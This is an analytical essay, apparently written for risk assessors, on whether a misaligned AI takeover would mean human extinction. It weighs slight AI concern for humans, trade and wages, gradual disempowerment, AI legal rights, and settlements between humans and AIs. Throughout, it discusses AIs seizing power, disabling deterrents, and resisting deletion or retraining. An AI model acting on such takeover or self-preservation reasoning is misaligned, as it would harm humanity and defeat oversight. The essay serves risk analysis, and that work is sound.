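| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output |
| One month's delay | 1.7 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's remaining output |
| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies, at 100 watts each | 2 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output |
| A thousand times that, to grow food and run shelters | 2 parts in a trillion of the Sun's output |
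| Digital copies of people (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1 part in a trillion of all its resources, or less |

The 100 watts is Yudkowsky's figure, and the thousandfold allowance for food and shelter is a guess. If the AI also used other stars, every row based on the Sun's output would be a much smaller share of the total.

Christiano compares these shares with what people spend. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to protect nature, to avoid harming strangers they hardly care about, and to honour gods they doubt exist.

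With costs this low, slight preferences decide what happens. Let c be the cost of keeping humans alive, as a share of everything the agent will eventually have. Let v be the value it places on their survival, as a share of the value it places on everything it will have. It spares them if

v > c

If c is a billionth and v is a millionth, the agent's concern is a thousand times larger than it needs to be. If v is zero, the agent will kill people if sparing them takes any resources, which is the case Soares describes. The value of v can also be negative. Christiano notes that an AI with a slight wish to see humans gone might kill them even if it gained no resources.

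### Whether slight concern would be the right kind

Soares replied that his post was only about an indifferent AI. He did not dispute the estimate of what it would take to spare humans. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he thinks making an AI care about people themselves, even a tiny bit, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its makers intend.

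People who want to preserve nature might also want to rid it of parasites that eat animals alive. Soares thinks an AI that liked humans might similarly change them to suit it better, or replace them with something it preferred. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he adds that human kindness has many particular details that would probably differ in a very different mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Giving an AI some human values, they argue, is not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight. They ask what an AI might do if it gave a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want":

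- It might grant every wish, until somebody wished for the end of humanity.
- It might separate people and grant their wishes, with most of them ruining their own minds or lives.
- It might build a small world that satisfied people's cruel wishes as well as their kind ones.
- It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever.
- It might let people change, but steer them towards its own strange preferences.
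- It might count nearly all animals equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms.
- It might turn people into digital copies and leave them alone, until one copy became a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they expect that an AI would not care about humans in any such way. But most of their examples leave people alive. A world stuck with the values of the 2020s could be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be extinction. So the list is better evidence that slight concern would not produce a good future than that it would not keep people alive. An AI could keep people alive without a complete account of human happiness if it slightly preferred not to kill the people it found and wanted nothing that conflicted with that preference.

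One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might acquire this sort of preference, respecting the boundaries of beings that already exist without caring about humans in particular or wanting to create more of them. Another reader asked why today's chatbots, which seem to care about people, are not evidence against Soares's view. He answered that a system can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. The reader replied that after chatbots learn to predict text, companies train them further to favour some responses over others. Both are right within limits. Further training does change what a system does, but kind behaviour from a system with little power is weak evidence of what it would do if it held all the power.

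A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued for pessimism on the grounds that if developers could make an AI care about people even after it became a superintelligence, they would also have succeeded well enough to prevent a takeover. This argument is strong for an AI that cares a great deal about people. But an AI that gave people only a millionth of its total concern could still have good reason to take over, so a takeover would not prove that it had no concern for them.

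Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it and dealt with it in many ways, because that civilisation would have been important to it. He says he could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not 10%. His evidence is largely analogies with humans, who are a single case and who evolved among other people they needed. Soares's claim that the target is narrow also rests largely on examples. Neither has a measurement of how often training produces the relevant kind of lasting concern.

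| Question | Soares and Yudkowsky | Christiano and Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| Would a completely indifferent AI in full control kill everyone? | Yes | They don't rest their case on denying it |
| Would sparing people cost much? | They don't rest their case on it | No, a billionth of its resources or less |
| Would a misaligned AI care slightly about living people? | Probably not in a way that helps them | Quite possibly; Christiano could accept a chance of about 50%, but not 10% |
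| Would slight concern keep people alive? | Only if it took exactly the right form | Usually, unless conflict or some other aim outweighed it |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the last two questions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", although they do not claim certainty. A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, described the dispute as "unresolved", and it still is. But Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about how few resources an AI would need to give up to keep humans alive. If the amount is this small, the expected gain in resources can't by itself justify near-certainty of extinction. Near-certainty requires confidence that the AI would have no useful concern for people, or that something would stop it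 from acting on that concern.

### Payment from distant civilisations

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive because someone else cared about them. Greenblatt suggests that it might later meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humans alive. Some writers also expect "acausal trade", in which two civilisations that can never communicate each predict what the other would do in return for a favour, and act accordingly. On this theory, an AI might spare humans because a distant civilisation that cares about them would then be more likely to do something the AI values.

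Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he thinks at least one popular argument for cooperation without contact is confused. Greenblatt admits that the AI would have to take such considerations seriously, and that other civilisations might have better uses for their resources, but he replies that a tiny fraction of those resources would be enough to keep humans alive. His reply is reasonable if many such civilisations exist, but nobody knows whether any do, so an assessor should not rely on them. Whether living humans could offer enough in trade to support themselves is a separate question.

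### When slight concern is not enough

An AI can care about people a little, but not enough to keep them alive. If it would spend no more than the equivalent of one dollar to keep a person alive, and food, air and shelter cost more than that in an economy that is taking the Earth apart, the person dies. But the estimates above suggest that keeping people alive would cost very little compared with the AI's eventual wealth. Greenblatt identifies three conditions under which slight concern might still not be enough to save them.

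The AI may be impatient. The loss from a month's delay is one part in 60 billion only if the AI values energy in the distant future as much as energy now. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it nearly 1%, about 500 million times as much. Concern for humans of one part in a million would then be far too weak to outweigh that loss. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover that took years and might prefer a deal with humans.

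Several AIs may also be racing each other. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every week, and one pauses for four weeks to protect the Earth. Its rival ends up with 16 times as much industry, so the share held by the AI that paused falls from half to about 6%. If both agreed to pause together, each would lose almost nothing. Keeping humans alive can therefore set the AIs back very little as a group but ruin any one of them that does it alone.

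Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would end the conflict early. If he is right, the conflict is less dangerous, and people's survival depends more on that AI's goals. Several AIs could also settle their differences peacefully and leave humans out of the agreement.

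The last possibility is that an AI might prefer that people live, know that this would take few resources, and still fail to arrange it by mistake. People and organisations are bad at attending to extremely small priorities that differ from the rest of their work. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a billionth of its value is $1,000, and its directors would be unlikely to hold a meeting about it. Greenblatt thinks such an error by an AI is plausible but unlikely, because an AI managing an enormous industrial expansion might be better than any human organisation at keeping track of small aims.

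### Shelters and digital copies

An AI that cared slightly about humans would have little reason to preserve the Earth if it could satisfy that concern with fewer resources. Greenblatt points out that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run digital copies.

Living in a shelter counts as survival, however bad the conditions. But an AI that cares only that the human species continues could keep 10,000 people alive and let more than 99.999% of humanity die. That would not be extinction if the survivors could go on having children, but it would kill more people than any published estimate for a nuclear war. An AI that cares slightly about each living person may therefore let far fewer people die than one that cares slightly about the species.

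Whether people survive as digital copies is less clear. Greenblatt counts copying as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. He also counts as death any change that people have not agreed to and that effectively turns them into someone else, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. Soares says he would count most futures where some copy of humanity continues as futures where people died, because they begin with the destruction of everyone's body.

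Consent is a sensible test of whether someone has been wronged, but it doesn't show that a copy is the same person or that it is conscious. If extinction means the death of every human being with no descendants, counting copies as survivors requires an argument on both points. An assessor should report living people and digital copies separately, so that readers who reject the argument can still use the estimate.

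Some outcomes may also be worse than death. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an AI with a trace of human kindness could also have a trace of human cruelty, such as a taste for power over others or for the suffering of its enemies. Any people it kept alive would be unable to resist. Even if it treated them well, they would have permanently lost control of their future, so survival in a shelter would usually still be an existential catastrophe.

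### Confusing no concern with slight concern

The usual mistake is to answer an argument about an indifferent AI as if it were about a slightly concerned one, or the reverse. Yudkowsky complains that when he explains why an indifferent AI would not leave the Earth its sunlight, people answer that AIs will love humans as parents do. He says that if he had argued that AIs won't love humans, somebody would have answered that the solar system is large. The claim about parental love may be true, but it rejects the assumption of indifference and doesn't answer the argument about sunlight.

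People who expect extinction can make the same mistake. Christiano argues that an AI with even slight concern for humans would leave them enough to live on, because it would give up so little by doing so. Replying that the AI would gain by taking the last of the sunlight doesn't answer him, because his argument already accounts for that gain. They would have to show that the AI has no such concern, that its concern is of the wrong kind, or that something prevents the AI from acting on it.

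The mistake also affects what people believe about their own chances of survival. Shulman objected that many readers take statements like Soares's to mean that everyone will almost certainly be killed, and that most people care more about that than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares replied that he was answering a narrower question and had not thought much about whether people might keep a small corner of the universe, because losing the rest mattered far more to him. He still thinks people would be unlikely to survive under confinement.

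An assessor can avoid the confusion by writing down the value of v that each argument assumes. For example, if there is a 40% chance that v is exactly zero, the argument from indifference supports at most a 40% chance of extinction. It doesn't apply to the other 60%, where the outcome depends on whether v is positive or negative, exactly what the AI values, and whether it is impatient, racing a rival or careless.

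## Judging whether trade would keep humans alive

An AI that placed no value on human life might still leave people alive if they had something to sell it. This possibility matters most if no AI ever seizes power. Companies and governments might keep buying AI labour because it is cheaper and better, until AIs did most of the world's work. Humans would then have to live on what they earned, owned or were given.

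Economists have a sound reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Their reasoning shows that humans could still find work, but not that they would earn enough to buy food.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The reason is opportunity cost, which is what a party gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose that a machine run by an AI and a human worker can each spend a day on designs or on repairs:

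| | Designs in a day | Repairs in a day | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it could make five designs in the time it spends on a repair, while the person could make only half of one in the time she spends on a repair. Suppose they trade two designs for each repair. The person does two repairs and receives four designs, where she could have made only one herself. The machine saves a tenth of a day, makes ten more designs in that time and keeps six after giving her four.

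Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith applied the principle to AI to answer the fear that humans will become obsolete like horses. He argued that if AIs never have enough computing power for all the valuable things they could do, they will leave less valuable tasks to people. *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a similar argument from the fact that skilled workers can't teach at a university while they are working on an assembly line. A reader objected that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that kept its human staff would go out of business. People could still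 keep their jobs by accepting a twentieth of the pay, but they might not be able to live on it.

### A plot of land

The example so far leaves out the cost of the person's food. Suppose each design is worth $10 and she makes four a day, 250 days a year, so she earns $10,000. The plot of land that feeds one person earns $1,000 a year as farmland, but an AI firm could earn $50,000 a year by covering it with solar panels and computers. If many such firms compete for land, the rent will rise towards $50,000. Farmers will then have to charge at least that much for a year's food, and her wages will buy about a fifth of it.

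She can't solve this by bargaining. Her repairs save the machine ten designs a day, so it would never pay her more than $25,000 a year, which is half of what she needs. She starves even though both sides gain from the trade. Without it, she would have only $2,500 worth of designs and the machine would have less time.

Rents would rise this far only if firms wanted more land than deserts and other poor ground could supply. Even then, if better farming let people grow the same food on a fiftieth of the land, the rent on the land they needed would be $1,000 again.

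Salib and Goldstein concede that comparative advantage protects people only if they don't use up the resource the AI is shortest of. An AI that is short of chips can pay people in food and energy, which it can spare. An AI that is short of energy would rather do the work itself, using less energy, and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Factories can keep making more chips, but nobody can make more land or sunlight on Earth, so this condition seems more likely to hold at first than in the long run.

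### What people own

If the person in the example owns her plot, she can farm it without paying rent. She is no more productive than before, but she survives as long as she keeps the land. At a 5% return, a plot that could earn $50,000 a year is worth about $1 million. A 2% property tax would cost her $20,000 a year. Even if she spent all her wages on the tax, she would have to rent out a fifth of the land that feeds her to pay the rest.

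For humanity as a whole, the important figure is its share of total income. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the human share of income falls to 1%. People would have ten times today's income and could buy plenty of anything AIs can make more of. But they would bid for a fixed amount of land against AIs with 99 times their income. If rent takes 5% of all income and people spend half of theirs on land, they can rent a tenth of the land. If their share of income falls to 0.1%, they can rent only a hundredth.

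At Bangladesh's population density, eight billion people would occupy about 5% of the world's land outside Antarctica, though most countries use far more land per person. A tenth of the land might therefore be enough, but a hundredth would be too little without much better ways of growing food. These figures are averages, and billions of people own little besides their ability to work. They would depend on governments or richer people to share.

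Ownership also protects people only while others respect it. Native Americans lost nearly all their land despite signing treaties with the United States government.

### Forecasts of wages

The fullest argument that wages could fall too low to live on is Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as technology that can replace human workers in every task, and uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

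Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is aY / L.

As an illustration, suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AIs multiply the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about a sixteenth of its old level, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Technology that doubled output would then bring the wage back to its old level.

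For this reason, Epoch AI is fairly hopeful about the early years, when AIs might speed up invention, but pessimistic about the long run, because technology has physical limits. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to the same land pushes wages down. When only humans worked, starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence, because as workers died, the survivors could earn more. With AIs in the market, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Epoch AI guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are personal judgement and were not calculated from the formula.

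Wages might also rise before they fell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in which wages grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before machines can do the last of those tasks. If that is right, good wages in the early years of AI would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

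Other forces could keep pay up. Laws might protect human jobs, and some customers might prefer human service. As AI makes most goods cheap, people could also spend a growing share of their money on the few things that still need slow human labour. Salib and Goldstein point out that farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the American economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. Citing a 2025 review by Trammell and Korinek, they also say economists agree that machines and workers have complemented each other so far. But none of those machines could do every job. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

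### Horses after the tractor

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Farmer Mac's *"Pasture" Prime?* (2025) attributes the decline to cars and tractors. Horses could pull a plough as well as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

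The number of horses fell by an average of 4.7% a year. If horses live about 20 years, a herd shrinks at roughly that rate when its owners stop breeding replacements, so this decline would not require much killing.

Numbers later recovered in part because people enjoy riding. An industry survey estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2003. The Department of Agriculture counted only 3.75 million horses, mules and donkeys in 2002, but it left out most owners who don't farm, and Kilby considers the industry's figure the most complete. That figure covers only horses, so it is not strictly comparable with the counts from before the recovery, which included mules.

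Some horses live outside the human economy. A 1971 federal law protects wild herds on public land in the American West. In 2006, officials aimed to keep about 28,000 horses and donkeys there and removed the surplus. Humans decide how many wild and domestic horses survive, and an AI that spared people out of slight concern might likewise decide how many people survive.

The analogy between humans and horses is limited, because horses owned nothing, could not vote and did not decide whether to have foals. Humans own nearly all the world's land and companies, write its laws and would own the first machines that replaced them. So the analogy is a fair guide to what happens to someone who has only labour to sell, but a poor one for someone with property and a vote. This difference will matter only as long as human property rights and votes are respected.

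### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would bother to trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they misunderstand why, since ants could do useful work for little money. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that the colony could be hired to clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, which is less than a human cleaner would cost. Ants could also clear pipes and clean the outsides of tall buildings.

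People can't force ants to provide these services. Grace thinks people don't trade for them because they can't communicate with ants, which might also be unable to remember a bargain. If people could ask ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AIs can talk to humans, so she thinks humans might not become useless to them as easily as the comparison with ants suggests.

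But a capable agent could replace a trading partner with a better one. Someone who hired ants to clear pipes would stop once a cheaper robot could do the job. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans do, which would make people less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people.

The usual examples of comparative advantage take both partners as given, so they leave out the possibility of replacing one. A country can't normally turn its neighbour's land and people into a more productive country, but an AI might be able to do something close to that. In the land example, the person's work is worth at most $25,000 a year to the machine, while the land that feeds her could earn an AI firm $50,000. The machine would gain more from trading with her than from ignoring her, but it would gain most from replacing her. Being able to talk to the machine would let her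 offer to move off the land, but it wouldn't change those figures.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and even harmful ideologies need living followers.

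If AIs did people's work better than people do, strikes and boycotts would lose their force, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area would also make people lose it faster in others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping humans in control would tend to lose to those that didn't.

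Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable, and perhaps become rich, but have less and less say. Even this could be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. In the absolute form, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers stop making what people need because they can earn more from AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of a similar path, from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, from making sure people's needs are met.

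The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice what was happening and write new rules.

Governments also support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. This is some evidence that support doesn't end when usefulness does, though pensioners vote and have relatives who work. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument. A single country that reserved enough farmland for its people could prevent extinction if it could keep that land from richer or stronger rivals that had given theirs to machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it could, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

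### Legal rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to make peace more profitable than war by giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. At present an AI is its owner's property. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to delete or retrain it, so it has little to lose by fighting. They model the situation as a game with these invented payoffs:

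| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to each than the 5,000 it could win by a surprise attack.

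This sum counts a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that peace takes more trades to become the better choice, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to 3 / 0.001, or 3,000. For the total to pass 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only 0.06% a year with one trade a year. Peace is therefore the better choice only if trade is frequent and valuable compared with what a war would win.

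Trust would also remain a problem, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If lasting peace is worth 6,000, staying peaceful is the better choice only for a side that thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50%.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among humans. There has been less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were human, and neither could run the other's economy without the other's people.

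Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs that are strong enough to do serious harm but not sure of winning. They would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, since a sudden gain in power could make attacking the better choice for them again. Property rights could cause a different problem by letting AIs bid for farmland for themselves. A law could prevent this by letting them own money and computers but not the land that feeds people.

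### Negotiated settlements

Some people expect a misaligned AI to settle with humanity because war would cost both sides something. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and c the war's cost to it, as a share of everything at stake. On average it would get p − c by fighting. It will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much, so the most that humans can get is

1 − p + c

If p is 50% and c is 10%, humans could get at most 60%. If p is 99.9% and c is 0.1%, they could get at most 0.2%. That share of the world's land outside Antarctica is about 270,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of New Zealand. At Bangladesh's population density, it would hold about 350 million people. Such a settlement would prevent extinction but leave more than nine in ten people without enough land.

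A settlement that covered future resources could be far better for people. If the AI expected to collect all the Sun's energy, 0.2% of that energy would be over four million times what reaches the Earth. The AI could leave people the whole planet and still give up much less than the most they could demand.

But humans would need a reason to believe that the AI would keep its side of the bargain. It would probably grow more powerful and stand to lose less by fighting, until it could take back whatever it had given. Humans might also break their promises, and they would have a reason to attack early, while they could still win. Rational opponents can also go to war because they misjudge each other's strength or want something they can't divide, but an AI could demonstrate its strength, and most resources can be divided.

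People could try to keep c high with a device that would destroy chips and power stations if the AI attacked. But the device might go off by accident, and the AI might learn to disable it. A settlement therefore looks plausible while each side can still hurt the other. It would probably fail as the AI grew stronger, unless people had a lasting way to make the AI keep to it or the AI had some concern for people.

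### Gains from trade without enough to eat

Having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that humans can make a living, though optimists often reason that it does. Humans will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, but gains from trade only make people better off than they would be without trade, which may not be enough to survive. Someone who can buy only a fifth of the food she needs will starve, even though she is better off than someone who can buy none.

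Wages below subsistence would not by themselves mean extinction, though pessimists may treat them as proof of it. Children and many pensioners earn no wages now and live on what their families, savings and governments provide. If human labour became worthless, everyone could still survive as long as people kept enough land and income from companies.

To judge whether people in a forecast would survive, it helps to measure their income in food. Suppose an average person's wages buy 20% of the food she needs, income from property buys 50% and public support buys 40%. The total is 110%, so she survives. But if the government gets most of its revenue from AI firms and they persuade it to end that support, she has only 70%, even though every trade she makes still benefits both sides.

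## Combining the answers into a judgement

The answers to the earlier questions can be combined into probabilities for three outcomes: a catastrophe from which people recover, survival with a permanent loss, and extinction. Let q be the chance that a disaster or takeover happens on a world scale, and e the chance that it ends the species, either at once or before the survivors recover. Let l be the chance that people who do survive never rebuild, or never regain control of their future. Then:

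Recoverable catastrophe = q × (1 − e) × (1 − l)

Survival with permanent loss = q × (1 − e) × l

Extinction = q × e

If q is 10%, e is 5% and l is 20%, the results are 7.6%, 1.9% and 0.5%. The three results should add up to q, so adding them is a quick way to catch mistakes. An existential catastrophe covers the last two outcomes, so its chance here is 2.4%.

Nobody can measure these inputs for an event that has never happened. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review of how researchers quantify existential hazards, describes such work as speculative. But a written estimate at least lets other people see which input they disagree with.

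### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give an unusually explicit estimate of e for an AI takeover. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and he counts the outcome as extinction only if the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years. He warns that the notes are "pretty low-effort" and that the topic is very speculative.

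He begins with people dying as a by-product of the AIs' industrial growth:

1. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at 85%. They might care a little, or expect someone else to reward them for it.
2. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, for a slight motive that works.
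3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 72%.
4. The AIs might not want rapid growth at all, which raises the chance that most people survive to about 75%.

So industrial growth has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

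The AIs might also want people dead. Humans are prominent in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and puts the chance that it causes extinction at 4%. Finally, killing people might help the AIs win or keep power. If industrial growth has not already caused extinction, he puts the chance that the takeover itself does so at 5%.

Adding 15, 4 and 5 gives 24%. If the three causes are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one of them would be enough to kill everyone. Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which almost nobody dies.

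### Which input matters most

Greenblatt does not spell out how he gets from these steps to 15%, but he does say that AIs with no motive to spare people would kill everyone as they expanded. His figures fit a simple reconstruction. Suppose there is a 90% chance of rapid growth, and that a motive which proves too weak leaves a 13% chance that growth kills everyone. Extinction through industrial growth is then

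0.9 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.13) = 15%

The table doubles one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Greenblatt's figure | Doubled | Chance of extinction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive to keep humans alive | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Motive too weak to work | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| Extinction through a wish to kill | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| Extinction through the takeover itself | 5% | 10% | 27% |

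The starting point is 22%, so only the first input changes the chance of extinction much. The second input matters more for the death toll, since doubling it raises the chance that growth kills a large share of people from 25% to 36%.

People also disagree most about the first input, the chance that AIs would care even a little. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put it at no more than 10% to 15%, mostly from the hope of trading with aliens. The chance of extinction is around 80% with that figure and about 51% with the 50% that Paul Christiano said he could accept.

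Greenblatt doubts that moving from 10% to 90% should change what most people do, because humans would lose control of their future either way. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't help to judge whether the takeover would mean extinction.

### A more polarised forecast

Levin, who has written a reply to Greenblatt, expects AI either to kill very few people or to kill nearly everyone. His forecast does not assume a takeover:

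| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

He says this implies that about 89% of people would die on average in a takeover. That figure follows if the last two rows are both takeover outcomes and the middle row means that half of humanity dies on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89%.

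Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks defences tend to hold and then fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He compares this with air accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

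The argument about resistance is good while people can still hurt the AI, but weaker once the AI can disarm them. The air accidents are a poor comparison because passengers all suffer the same impact, while humanity is spread across a planet. Colonised peoples often fought back, lost most of their numbers and still left survivors. Levin's last row combines extinction with captivity, so his estimate for extinction alone could be anything up to 29%.

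### Christiano's figures and overlapping probabilities

In 2023 Christiano published separate guesses for several bad outcomes, and warned that his numbers changed from day to day:

- AI takeover: 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for AIs that those AIs build later.
- Most humans die because of a takeover: 11%.
- Most humans die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war: 9%.
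- Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia: 15%.

By these figures, a takeover has an even chance of killing most people. His total for an irreversibly ruined future is 46% (22 + 9 + 15). He leaves out the 11% for those deaths because the 22% already includes it.

It is easy to count the same outcome twice when adding these estimates. Christiano's total for most humans dying is 11 + 9, or 20%. Adding that to the 22% and the 15% would give 57%, which counts the deadly takeovers twice. Adding Greenblatt's 15% for extinction to the 25% that already includes it would be the same mistake. The error grows with the probabilities. Three independent causes with a 40% chance each add up to an impossible 120%, while the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%.

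Hazards can overlap too. If an AI released an engineered virus, one assessor might file the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, and adding their estimates would count those deaths twice.

### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect everyone to die if any group builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). This claim is conditional, so if people might never build such a system, the overall chance of extinction from this cause is lower than the chance if somebody does. For example, if there is a 60% chance that somebody builds it and a 95% chance of extinction if they do, the overall chance is 57%.

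Greenblatt's 25% starts a step later, after a takeover. If superintelligence kills everyone only by taking over, then

chance of extinction if built = chance of takeover if built × chance that a takeover kills everyone

The product can reach 95% only if both chances on the right are at least 95%. With Greenblatt's 25%, the product is only 25% even if takeover is certain. Near-certainty about extinction therefore requires a very strong case that takeover would lead to extinction, as well as a very strong case that takeover will happen.

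*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a page from the volunteer project AISafety.info, explains Yudkowsky's pessimism with a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000. An improvement that doubles them raises the chance of survival from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If the odds are even, the same improvement raises it from 50% to 67%. This explains why Yudkowsky expects so little from any single safety measure, but it isn't evidence that humanity is at the low end of the curve.

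### Figures for "doom"

A probability of "doom" means little until the person quoting it specifies the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's estimate as 46% among varying views of extinction risk, and the AISafety.info page lists him at 20% among people who give "probabilities of extinction". But the 46% is his probability of an irreversibly ruined future, and the 20% is his probability that most humans die, so neither is an estimate of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes after its list that definitions of doom differ, and AISafety.info gives Christiano's wording in a footnote, but a reader who copies either number will probably omit the qualification.

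Survey questions can combine extinction with other outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A researcher who had extinction in mind and one who had comfortable captivity in mind could both have answered 5%, so nobody can work out a probability for extinction alone from the results.

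### The forecasting tournament

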